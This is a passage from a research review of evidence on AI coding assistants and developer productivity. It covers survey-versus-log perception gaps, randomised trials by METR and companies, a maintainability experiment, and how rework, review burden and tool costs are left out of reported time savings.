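|---|---|---|
| Positive | 71.1% | 54.5% |
| Neutral or no effect | 16.7% | 29.9% |
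| Negative | 6.7% | 14.3% |
| Mixed | 5.6% | 1.3% |

The comparison is exploratory because the two columns mostly describe different people doing different work, and some papers contributed several results. It can't show how much any one person exaggerates.

Part of the difference may come from how the questions were worded. Wittig and colleagues point out that people who disagree with a statement such as "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that nothing changed or that things got worse. In a summary, both answers look like no benefit. Most of the studies were also one-offs, so few respondents had much chance to learn how their work held up.

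A survey of developers at the bank BNY Mellon had the same flaw in its answer options (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond the Commit*). It asked how much time Copilot saved them each week, with choices from "No time savings" to "2+ hours per week". Developers whom Copilot had slowed down had no accurate answer to choose, and those who thought it saved them a whole day could choose only "2+ hours".

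Even so, the bank's developers who liked Copilot did not always report that it saved them much time. Of the roughly 2,900 who answered, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with it, yet about 60% reported saving less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and reported time saved was only 0.34. Nearly 400 people were very satisfied but reported saving no more than about half an hour, while more than 100 reported saving over two hours but were neutral or unhappy. The bank had no reliable usage records to compare with these answers, so their accuracy is unknown.

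### Surveys beside usage logs

JetBrains, which makes code editors and an AI assistant for them, has compared developers' opinions with records of what developers did. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 62 professionals who used AI for coding and analysed editor logs from 800 other developers, covering October 2022 to October 2024. Half of the 800 had used JetBrains' assistant every month from April 2024, and the other half had never used it.

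In the survey, 82% said that AI had raised their productivity. The logs partly fit this, as the number of characters AI users typed per month grew by an average of 587 each month, compared with 75 for non-users, or about eight times as fast. But their monthly deletions grew by an average of 102 each month, compared with 7.6, or about thirteen times as fast. Half of the survey respondents nevertheless said that AI had not changed how often they edited their code. AI users also switched back to the editor from other windows more often over time, while non-users did so less often, but only a quarter of respondents had noticed more switching between tasks.

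This is weaker evidence of a perception gap than it looks. The survey and the logs cover different people, so we can't tell whether any particular developer misjudged their own work. Deletions include backspaces and undone typing as well as discarded AI code. The logs also don't measure time saved, and people who adopted AI may have had heavier workloads for other reasons.

Matching each person's answer to their own records would be a stronger test. Lobentanzer describes one from medicine, in which 86.5% of 252 physicians thought an AI note-taking tool had reduced their documentation time. Those who thought so were no more likely than the rest to have had a reduction.

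### Why the estimates go wrong

Researchers have proposed several causes, and the experiments so far support some better than others. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct tests, three preregistered experiments (the researchers fixed the plan in advance) with 2,691 people. The tasks, such as adding two numbers, finding a spelling mistake or summarising a short article, all took less than five minutes. Participants who used AI had a chat window running GPT-4o, by then an old model.

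After METR's trial, developers believed that AI had saved them 20% of the time. If they went by their own time records, they must have imagined that a task that took 119 minutes with AI would take about 149 minutes without it. In the trial, the equivalent time without AI was 100 minutes. The developers may have misjudged how long the work would take without AI, or misremembered how long it took with AI. METR asked only for a single overall estimate, which can't separate these errors.

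Yu and colleagues tested estimates of the time with and without AI separately, and on short tasks the estimates for working without AI were close. One group forecast an average of 99 seconds without AI and 43.3 with it. Another group did the tasks and took 93.7 seconds without AI and 86.2 with it. The forecast saving was 55.7 seconds and the measured one 7.5, and almost all of the error was in the time with AI. The test covered only forecasts of very simple jobs, so someone looking back on a week's programming could still misjudge how long it would have taken without AI.

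Forgetting the time spent waiting for AI and checking its output could explain less than half of the perception gap. In METR's labelled recordings, developers who could use AI spent about 4% of their time waiting for it and about 9% reviewing and cleaning up its output. On a 119-minute task, that comes to about 15 minutes. A developer who forgot all of it would still remember about 104 minutes of work, far more than the 80 that the estimates imply.

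On the short tasks, people using AI spent an average of 48.7 seconds writing the request and 37.6 seconds dealing with the answer. On the easier versions, they were about 10 seconds slower with AI than without it. Neither study asked people to estimate the time each step took, so these figures don't show that people failed to notice it.

*Less effort felt as less time.* *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu and colleagues, 2026) also reports a version of the experiment with 1,237 people. AI made no significant difference to the time people took overall, but it lowered the effort they reported by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that people confuse effort with time. This also fits METR's trial, where some developers said that working with AI felt easier and 69% kept using Cursor afterwards. Others noticed no difference, and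 Becker and colleagues found unclear support for the explanation that developers traded speed for ease.

None of these studies varied the effort while keeping the time the same, so the idea that people mistake ease for speed remains a plausible theory. It also has trouble explaining the forecasts. People made them before doing the tasks, so only the ease they expected could have misled them. They expected AI to save about 68 seconds and a highly intelligent human helper to save about 17, so the expectation was specific to AI.

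Practice didn't correct the error, at least in the short run. In the third experiment in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to do two tasks either with or without AI. Those who had used AI then chose it for 44.5% of easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster, although people who chose AI for those tasks took about seven seconds longer. Random assignment makes this good evidence that using AI can worsen people's judgement of it. But the experiment covered a single session, and participants had no bill or deadline from which they could learn that they were wrong.

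*Switching to tasks that AI does well* can inflate the overall saving even when people estimate every task correctly, as METR's example of the engineer and the pull requests showed. METR also describes an academic who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and the rest of the week working as before. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 weeks, so the academic can honestly report working 3.9 times as fast, even if the website hardly matters.

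This cause can't explain the gap in METR's trial or in the freelancer trial, because both fixed the tasks before anyone used AI. It could explain much of the difference between speed and value in METR's survey. Respondents reported both numbers themselves, though, so the difference supports the theory but doesn't measure how much switching occurred. The size of the difference surprised METR, which had expected more people to report enormous speed-ups on low-value work.

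## What do later controlled trials show, and when do they stop counting?

METR's early-2025 trial, in which AI slowed developers down while they believed it was helping, is a poor guide to today's tools. METR started a second trial in August 2025 to see how the effect had changed, and soon had trouble finding people willing to work without AI.

### METR's second trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they did not trust them. The trial covered 57 developers, 143 repositories (separate stores of project code) and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers had taken part in the first trial, and METR recruited the other 47 from a wider mix of open-source projects, including smaller and newer ones. The procedure was the same as in the first trial.

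The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) points out that some online posts still misread the 18% as a new finding about productivity.

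METR believes the trial missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. A growing share of developers said they would not want to do half their work without AI. In a survey, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but two hours with it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

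If developers hold back even a few such tasks, a trial can miss much of the saving. Suppose those tasks would take a tenth of a new recruit's hours without AI, and that AI cuts the time for them by 90% and the time for everything else by the 4% that METR measured. The recruit would then save 12.6% of their time, about three times the measured figure. METR thinks the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, but it considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true speed-up.

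Some of the time records were unreliable too. Developers who used agents often worked on something unrelated while they waited, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those. Abandoned tasks have no completion time, so if they were the slowest to do by hand, leaving them out makes working without AI look quicker than it is.

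Developers also told METR that AI affected the quality of the finished work, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. METR does not report which version was better. Comparing only hours assumes the two versions are equally good, so it understates AI's benefit if the AI version came with more tests and overstates it if the AI version was sloppier, because whoever maintains the project will later spend some of the saved time on fixes.

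### One task, two models

In November 2026 METR tried a design that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing AI model further training). METR randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

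This result doesn't measure how much time either model saves compared with working by hand. If Opus 4.6 didn't change people's speed, Fable 5 made them 1.8 times as fast as working by hand. If Opus 4.6 doubled their speed, Fable 5 made them 3.6 times as fast. The 1.8 figure also depends on how steadily the Opus 4.6 group progressed. If that group had made all its progress in the first five hours and then got stuck, the Fable 5 group would have reached the same point only about 1.1 times as fast.

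Assigning a fixed task stops participants from choosing work that suits them, but a single optimisation job is not typical of a researcher's week. It is also unusually easy to score, because anyone can time the script. A fast script can still be hard for the next person to understand or change, and the 1.8 figure would not reflect that.

In ordinary work, a better model may not lead to more finished changes. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and developers using it in Claude Code mostly went back to Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) describes a study by Yining Hua of Harvard, who found that these developers' rate of merged work barely changed. The rate had risen far more when developers first adopted a coding agent.

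Hua's study wasn't randomised, but the developers didn't choose when to lose access, which removes one source of bias. It doesn't contradict METR's pilot, because Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so the step down was probably smaller, and the number of merges depends on reviewers and project needs as well as on how fast someone can produce code.

There is still little randomised evidence on coding agents. In January 2026, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* described studies of agents as few, with mixed results. METR has since added one trial whose estimates it does not trust and one pilot with no comparison to working without AI.

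### Trials inside companies

The largest trials tested coding assistants, not agents. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) summarises several of them before presenting its own. The biggest (Cui and colleagues, 2025) combined three field experiments with a total of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. The researchers randomly chose who got GitHub Copilot and compared the groups over two to eight months. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more tasks a week, and junior developers gained more than senior ones.

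The results for individual companies were smaller. According to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), access to Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and by 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture. Part of the difference may be that some people with access did not use the tool. If 60% of the people with access used Copilot and it raised their output by 26%, the average for everyone with access would rise by only 15.6%. A company that buys licences for all its staff should expect the smaller figure.

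In a trial that Paradis and colleagues published in 2025, Google randomly assigned 96 of its engineers to do the same realistic C++ task with or without three AI features: code completion, a chat assistant and "smart paste", which adapts pasted code to its surroundings. The engineers with AI were 21% faster on average, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the engineers' proficiency and familiarity with that kind of task. Senior engineers were faster with AI than junior ones, the reverse of the pattern in the three-company experiments.

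Borg and colleagues also describe a six-week experiment from 2024 with about 100 people at ANZ Bank. Participants solved short algorithmic problems in Python 42.3% faster with Copilot, and their code had fewer bugs. But these were exercises, so nobody had to maintain the code afterwards. In a 2025 trial with 51 developers at a multinational company, Butler and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in telemetry between those with and without Copilot. Most of the measured effects were medium or large, so the trial may have been too small to confirm them. In the trial's surveys and diaries, 84% of participants reported positive changes in their daily work.

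Several of these trials took place at companies that sell AI coding tools, including Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and Google, which tested its own features. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, counts METR's early-2025 trial as the first independent randomised trial among the studies it covers.

### Where the counting stops

The trials differ a good deal in size and method, but nearly all of them stop counting when the first developer finishes.

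| Study | What differed between the groups | Main result | When counting stops | Record of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's second trial | AI allowed or not, task by task | 18% less time for returning developers, 4% less for new ones | Task finished | Developers' comments |
| METR's fixed-task pilot | Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 | 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 | After eight hours of active work | How fast the script runs |
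| Three-company experiments | Copilot or no Copilot | 26% more tasks a week | Task completed | Whether the code builds |
| Google | Three AI features or none | 21% faster, not significant after adjustment | Task finished | None in Borg and colleagues' summary |
| ANZ Bank | Copilot or no Copilot | 42.3% faster | Task finished | Bugs and warning signs in the code |
| *Echoes of AI*, second phase | Starting code written with or without AI | No significant difference | A second developer's change finished | Automatic quality score, test coverage |

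Longer trials don't solve this. The three-company experiments lasted up to eight months, long enough for many defects to appear, but their main outcome was the number of completed tasks, which repairs can raise. The only indicator of quality in the results was the build success rate, which shows how often the code compiles into a working program. It fell significantly among developers with Copilot at Accenture, but with the three companies combined, it did not differ between developers with and without Copilot. A failed build is usually noticed within minutes, so this measure would miss a fault like the online shop's, where the code ran normally but sent parcels to the wrong address.

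When people from both groups work on the same code, a randomized trial can also assign repair time to the wrong group. Suppose a developer with Copilot merges a faulty change and a teammate without Copilot spends a day repairing it. The trial would record a fast task for the Copilot group and a slow week for the other group, and both results would make Copilot look better.

Surveys don't supply the missing evidence on long-term effects. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 surveys of people who use these tools. Most were short-term and asked about immediate productivity rather than long-term maintainability, and only four covered quality assurance.

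### When a second developer takes over

Borg and colleagues tested whether code written with AI is harder for the next person to change. They ran their experiment between October 2024 and January 2025 with volunteers, 95% of them professional developers. The experiment started with a small Java web application of about 2,500 lines for finding recipes.

In the first phase, developers added a feature to the recipe search, producing 39 valid solutions with AI and 37 without it. In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it with another feature, without using AI. Forty worked on code from the AI group and 35 on code from the other group. They did not know who had written it.

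The first developers were faster with AI, with a median time 30.7% shorter. That comparison wasn't random, because Borg and colleagues put people who already liked working with AI in the AI group so that participants would follow the rules. The second phase was properly randomised, and it showed no significant difference on any of the four measures:

| Second developer's result | Starting from AI-assisted code | Starting from code written without AI |
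|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average quality score (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of code lines that tests run | 70% | 70% |
| How productive they felt (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

The quality score is CodeHealth, a CodeScene measure that lowers a file's score for patterns that make code hard to follow, such as methods with too many branches. The averages were similar, but the code differed in some ways. Of the developers who started from AI-assisted code, 55% made an overly complex method worse, compared with 31% of the others. But only 8% introduced another weakness, the overuse of simple data types, compared with 26% of the others.

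Borg and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a starting assumption about the likely effect. When the first developer was a habitual AI user, the second was an estimated 12.6% faster, but the plausible range ran from about 46% faster to 33% slower. The probability of any speed-up was 76% with a neutral starting assumption and below 40% with a pessimistic one, so the data were too weak to show whether the second developer was faster. The analysis found a small improvement in CodeHealth, of 0.10 points, when a habitual AI user had written the original code, but the first developer's skill in Java mattered more.

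This is good evidence against a large penalty for the next developer, at least in a small application, but weak evidence against a modest one. Borg and colleagues calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They had 75, which gave them about a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one.

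The uncertainty matters because developers change most useful code more than once. The confidence interval for the difference in median time ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Suppose a feature would have taken three hours without AI, and AI saved 30.7% of that, or about 55 minutes. The experiment is compatible with two later changes more than doubling that saving, if each took 37 minutes less, as the medians suggest, or more than cancelling it, if each took 38 minutes longer.

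Borg and colleagues also discarded any solution that failed the acceptance tests, the automatic checks that the feature worked. That was reasonable for a study of maintainability, but it kept code with the most obvious defects from reaching the second developer. The experiment therefore tests whether working AI-assisted code is harder to extend. It doesn't measure the cost of AI-assisted code that fails those tests.

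Dropouts could also hide a problem. Only a third of the people invited to the second phase submitted a valid solution, and a developer who gave up on confusing code would have left no completion time. Borg and colleagues received no valid extension of the solution with the highest CodeHealth score, to which its author and an AI tool had added 3,094 lines. That may be chance, since 24 of the 75 solutions they counted had no valid extension, and those 24 had similar quality scores to the rest.

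The average CodeHealth score also doesn't penalise size. One participant used AI to add 10,788 lines for a feature that most people built with fewer than 200, and got the second-highest score in the first phase. About 90% of the addition was comments, tests and a styling library. Borg and colleagues worry more about this kind of bloat than about the quality of individual files. They also worry that developers who let AI do the thinking will have only a shallow understanding of their own systems.

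Even the times are partly self-reported. Nearly half of all participants took breaks, so Borg and colleagues replaced many of the recorded times with participants' own estimates, to the nearest half hour. Random assignment should spread the errors in these estimates evenly between the groups, but they still make a real difference harder to detect.

Borg works for CodeScene, and three of his co-authors are consultants at Equal Experts, which offers AI-accelerated software delivery. The team preregistered the design and published the data, which makes the conclusions easier to check. The experiment took place before coding agents became widespread, and nobody in the second phase used AI, although most developers who inherit code now would use it.

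### What a longer trial would need

Size is the first obstacle. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, is approximately:

n = 15.7 / d²

Detecting a medium effect (d = 0.5) takes about 63 people per group, or 126 in total, close to the 128 that Borg and colleagues were aiming for. Detecting a small effect (d = 0.2) takes about 390 per group, or 780 in total. If only a third of those invited finished, as in *Echoes of AI*, the researchers would have to invite more than 2,300 people for the second phase alone.

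A longer trial would also have to randomise whole teams or projects, so that those who write faulty code and those who repair it are in the same group. This makes the sample problem worse, because 50 teams of eight provide much less information than 400 independent developers. The researchers would have to keep failed and abandoned work in the results and link each later review, repair and incident to the change that caused it. Maintainers would need to be free to use AI, because most of them now use it.

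The follow-up would have to last for months, but AI tools change quickly. A team that began a one-year trial in late 2025 would now be reporting on tools that few developers still use. Recruitment problems also favor shorter trials. One of METR's ideas for persuading people to work without AI is to run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, which would leave even less time to measure later defects and rework.

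A cheaper option is to follow up on finished trials. METR knows which of its tasks allowed AI, and the developers did them in open-source projects whose later history is public. Researchers could look up how often someone repaired or reverted each change in the following year without asking the developers to do more work. This wouldn't recover the missing tasks, but for the rest, it would extend the comparison past the point when the developer stopped timing the work.

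## Why do defects and rework go missing from the figures?

A developer can answer a survey honestly, judge the time well and still give a figure that leaves out most of the cost of a faulty change. The costs arise too late to be included in the answer, or fall on someone else, and company records rarely help anyone trace them. METR's first trial suggests that people often misjudge the time too, but that is a separate error.

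### Where the costs drop out

Suppose a developer finishes a change on Tuesday, reports two hours saved in a survey on Friday, and hears about a fault a month later. Her answer was correct when she gave it, and she had little warning of the fault. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared merged changes by AI agents that later needed a verified fix with those that didn't. Across all projects, the two groups were nearly identical in review time, review comments, number of commits and further editing before the merge. Within a single project, a change with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix, but few people would check that before answering a survey.

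A published figure can take a long time to be corrected. The clearest case in *Vibe Coding* comes from outside software. Klarna announced how many staff its chatbot had replaced, then fifteen months later conceded that quality had fallen and began rehiring. No equally bold claim about coding has had a comparable test.

The extra work can also fall on someone other than the person who saved time. For example, a developer saves two hours by submitting a long AI-written change, and two reviewers each need an extra hour to understand it. If the company asks all three how much time AI saved them, the developer will answer two hours and the reviewers will probably answer none, because they were only doing their usual reviews. The company then counts two hours saved, even though the reviewers' extra two hours cancelled the saving.

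In the survey behind *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84.3% of developers who often used AI said it had not reduced the time they spent on code review. Their review time didn't necessarily rise, though one participant complained that AI-generated code "unfairly puts more onus on code reviewers". Developers also know that the tools make mistakes. In the productivity studies that Wittig and colleagues reviewed, results about time were almost all positive, but five of the eight results on how developers rated the tool were negative, mostly because of wrong answers or code. A survey that covers only hours saved doesn't record what developers know about these mistakes.

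Colleagues may not know that AI was involved. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analysed 1,250 interviews about AI at work, most of them with people outside software. Of the accounts that mentioned how much labour went into a piece of work, 82.4% described hiding the amount or letting it stay hidden. One software developer "had AI do all the work" while appearing to lead the project. Van Nuenen and colleagues add that the labour often reappears as checking and repair that nobody sees or credits. Someone who spends an afternoon correcting a colleague's faulty report can't attribute the lost time to AI without knowing that the colleague used it.

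An engineer investigating a failure can find the faulty line, its date and who committed it, but company records often don't show whether a person or a model wrote it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a record of origin kept only in the editor is lost before the merge. Labeling a whole pull request may not identify the source of the fault either, because a single request can contain human-written structure, generated code, generated tests and later human repairs. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes the same difficulty in studying the long-term effects of AI-written code.

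Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, combined several methods to find 850,157 commits by Claude Code in public projects up to autumn 2025. Searching only for the agent's own account, a common approach in studies of adoption, found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Codex leaves few traces in commits because projects usually squash its work, which combines all of a pull request's commits into one and loses the agent's name.

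Missing labels also make the difference in failure rates between AI-assisted work and other work look smaller. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes, half of them AI-assisted, and 6% of the AI-assisted changes fail compared with 3% of the rest. If only one AI-assisted change in ten carries a label, the company will find a failure rate of 6% among labelled changes and 4.4% among the others, so the gap will look about half its true size. The company will connect only three of the 30 failures in AI-assisted changes to AI. If AI-assisted changes failed less often than the rest, the missing labels would hide much of that advantage.

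Repairs also inflate a count of merged changes, as they did at the online shop. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product entirely with Codex. The team merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months, and Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". Later they set Codex to look for the same problems and open clean-up pull requests, most of which a person could review in under a minute. The clean-up then took the engineers much less time, but it also added to their count of merged pull requests. Lopopolo doesn't say how many of the 1,500 were clean-up.

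Not every fix is rework, though. Khosravani and Mockus found that 55.4% of Claude Code's commits had messages that mentioned fixing a bug, compared with 41.8% of human commits in the same projects. Some of those commits must have repaired old faults that people had written, and a company is right to count them as useful output. A total count of fixes doesn't separate them from repairs to recent AI-written code.

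Extra work of little value, like the dashboard in METR's example, inflates estimates of time saved. An O'Reilly article reports that 27% of AI-assisted work at Anthropic would not have happened otherwise. Some of that work was valuable, such as prototypes that informed decisions. The rest still takes up reviewers' time and testing capacity, because AI has made software easy to build but not equally easy to review, test and maintain.

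The same error can enter estimates for a whole economy. Tamkin and McCrory estimated in 2025 that the Claude chatbot raises productivity by roughly 17%. They found that people regularly used it for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%. METR thinks this estimate is probably too high. People may bring Claude the translations and memos that it handles five times as fast, and do more of them because they are quick. The rest of their translating and writing may speed up much less.

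Finally, people may have reasons to report success. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon employees were running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard of AI use. According to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, Amazon later withdrew the leaderboard because the pointless use had raised its cloud costs. A senior vice-president told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

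Managers face a different pressure, because they have to justify the investment. *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes an analysis of about 10,000 earnings calls, in which managers were consistently optimistic about AI but their optimism had no significant relationship to their companies' productivity. But the article also reports an Atlanta Federal Reserve study in which about 90% of executives said that AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies. Executives may be franker with researchers than with investors, in which case a figure depends as much on its audience as on who produces it.

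### The full sum

As a formula, the net saving looks like this:

Net saving = drafting time saved − added review − change in rework − change in incident cost − change in upkeep − tool cost

Each "change" is the amount with AI minus the amount without it. If AI reduces rework, the change is negative, and subtracting it increases the saving. All the terms have to be in the same unit, so a company working in hours would divide the tool's price by the cost of an hour of staff time. Drafting time includes writing requests to the AI and waiting for its answers. The drafting term should cover only work the company would have wanted anyway. Otherwise, a dashboard that nobody needed would be counted as hours saved.

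Researchers often leave out several of these terms. *ACEM* criticises productivity studies for ignoring the price of the tool and the effort of writing requests and evaluating the answers. Lobentanzer found in his review that checking and clean-up took up a substantial part of the time saved, and he argues that organisations should deduct the cost of human oversight from any benefit they project.

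Here is an example with invented numbers. A team makes 100 changes a month, with or without AI. AI cuts the drafting time for each change from six hours to four, but reviewing a change now takes an hour and a half instead of an hour. The number of changes that need rework rises from 10 to 18, and each takes six hours to rework. The number of incidents rises from one to two, and each takes 30 hours. Suppose for now that upkeep doesn't change and the tool is free.

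| Hours a month | Without AI | With AI | With AI, if it also halves rework time per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| Review | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Rework | 60 | 108 | 54 |
| Incidents | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 790 | 718 | 664 |
| Net saving | – | 72 | 126 |

A manager who asks the team how much drafting time AI saves will hear 200 hours. The net saving is 72 hours, or about 9% of the team's original 790 hours, because review takes 50 hours, rework 48 and the extra incident 30.

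After the extra review and the extra incident, the team has 120 hours left for additional rework. At six hours each, that covers 20 more changes than before, so the net saving reaches zero when 30 changes in every 100 need rework. It would also reach zero with 18 reworked changes if AI had saved 1.28 hours of drafting per change instead of the two hours that developers reported.

The rise in rework in this invented example is steep. Over the same period, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found only about 1.3 more verified fixes per 100 merges for agents than for people, though their method misses some repairs. With a rise of that size, this team would spend eight extra hours on rework instead of 48, for a net saving of 112 hours.

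The tool's price could matter more. The team's 790 hours are roughly the work of five people. At $100 an hour, the 72 hours saved are worth $7,200 a month, so a tool that cost more than about $1,400 per person a month would cancel the saving.

If AI also halves the time it takes to redo a change, from six hours to three, the team still reworks 18 changes instead of 10 but spends 54 hours on them, down from 60 before AI. The net saving rises to 126 hours, and the break-even point moves from 30 reworked changes to 60. A company that counted only the number of repairs would see an 80% rise and might conclude that AI was taking more time than it saved, even though rework hours had fallen by a tenth. Repairs can also take longer, for example if nobody on the team understands the generated code. At ten hours each, the same 18 repairs would bring the net saving to zero.

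Some evidence suggests that agents can do much of the repair work themselves. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents had written every commit in 76.4% of the pull requests for verified fixes that agents had opened. They excluded fixes by Codex, whose commits they couldn't identify. The figure doesn't measure how long people spent noticing the fault, deciding what to do or checking the result. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also point out that when an agent writes a change and then repairs it, no developer gains experience of that code. The team could then lose the hours it saved on rework when it has to maintain the code later.

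### Is the error systematic?

Leaving out a later cost makes the reported saving too high only if AI increased that cost.

| Source of error | Effect on the reported saving | What better records could do |
|---|---|---|
| The cost comes after the report | Too high if AI raises later costs, too low if it reduces them | Remove most of the error, if someone updates the figure months later |
| The cost falls on someone else | Too high if AI adds to colleagues' work, too low if it lightens it | Remove the error, if the company counts the whole team's hours |
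| No record links the failure to AI | Hides extra failures or a drop in failures | Reduce the error, though mixed changes stay hard to classify |
| Fixes count as new output | Too high if repairs become more common, too low if they become rarer | Remove most of the error, if developers mark repairs and link them to the original change |
| Extra low-value work counts as saved time | Too high | Reduce the error, though someone still has to judge what the work was worth |
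| People have reasons to show success | Usually too high | Very little |
| The tool's price is missing | Too high | Remove the error, because the company has the bill |

Only two of these errors reliably inflate the figure. One is leaving out the tool's price, which can't be negative. The other is counting unneeded work at the time it would have taken by hand, although a survey that asks only about the work people did before AI understates the savings, as METR's example of the engineer showed.

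Counting fixes as output can understate the gains from AI as well as exaggerate them. Suppose a team used to merge 100 new features and 20 repairs a month, and with AI it merges 115 new features and 5 repairs. The total is 120 both times, so a count of merged changes would miss both the 15% rise in new work and the fall in faults.

Quality gains are also easy to miss. When AI prevents a fault, there is no incident to log, and surveys of time saved on drafting don't include the repair hours the team avoided.

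The evidence is mixed on costs that can either rise or fall. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found more repairs after agents' merges than after people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs, and did not find a higher risk of defects in agent-assisted contributions. Khosravani and Mockus found that developers reverted Claude Code's commits less often than human ones, but reverted those of another agent, OpenHands, more often. Wittig and colleagues' review included three results on time to review or approval. One showed a significant increase, one a significant decrease and one no significant change.

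Maintenance work doesn't necessarily increase either. In a small trial, Borg and colleagues found no evidence that AI-assisted code was harder for a second developer to extend. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites the experiment to support building review and testing into the process around the model, arguing that maintainability depends more on them than on the model.

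There is still reason to expect more later work overall, because many teams use AI to make more changes. The invented team makes 100 changes a month in every version of the calculation. If it made 140, and each was just as likely to fail, it would have 40% more changes to review, rework and maintain. Some of that extra work is worth doing to get more useful software. But a company that reports the hours saved on all 140 changes and leaves out the extra work that follows will overstate its saving, even if AI doesn't lower the quality of the code.

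Employers may also not benefit from the time their staff save. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, a Bank of Korea study based on a representative survey of Korean workers, Suh and Oh (2026) found that AI reduced working time by 3.8%, but that the time saved had almost no correlation with changes in workers' output. Workers mostly took the time as leisure on the job. An employer that reports those hours as a business gain therefore overstates the gain, although measuring only output would miss the benefit to workers.

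Incentives to report success are harder to correct for, and some incentives have the opposite effect. Van Nuenen and colleagues note that admitting to AI use can make people look less competent, so some workers have reason to hide it, and their employer may underestimate how much AI contributed. Wittig and colleagues found no significant difference in the direction of results between grey literature (work published outside the usual academic channels, such as industry reports) and other studies, although their sample was small. Better records help only if people have no reason to distort them. Amazon's leaderboard used automatic records of activity on its own platform, but some employees raised their scores by giving the AI agents pointless work.

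## Who does the extra checking and repair?

When a reviewer spends an extra hour on a colleague's AI-written change, their company pays both salaries. But in open-source software, which anyone may use and propose changes to, the reviewer is often a volunteer who doesn't know the author. These projects keep public records of who wrote and reviewed each change, so researchers can check whether work is shifting between authors and reviewers.

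### Experienced maintainers after Copilot

GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. It officially supported Python, JavaScript, Ruby, TypeScript and Go, but not C, C#, C++, Java, PHP, R or Scala. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, used that difference as a natural experiment. Few people outside Microsoft had access to the preview, so they studied 2,755 of Microsoft's own open-source projects. They compared the year before the launch with the year after:

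Effect of Copilot = (after − before, supported languages) − (after − before, other languages)

The subtraction removes anything that affected all the projects equally, such as holidays. By this measure, Copilot raised lines added by 17.7%, commits by 4.1% and pull requests by 4.3%. It also raised follow-up commits, the corrections that authors add to a pull request after submitting it, by 2.4% for a given number of pull requests. This increase grew over time, with monthly estimates of 4% to 10% in the second half of the year. Because the corrections came before the merge, they are better evidence of extra checking than of repairs to finished code, although Xu and colleagues call them rework and treat them as a sign of technical debt.

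To see who did the checking, the researchers followed 1,699 people who had contributed to more than three of the projects. After the launch, the least active quarter made 43.5% more commits and opened 17.7% more pull requests, while the most active quarter (the study's "core contributors") reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits of their own.

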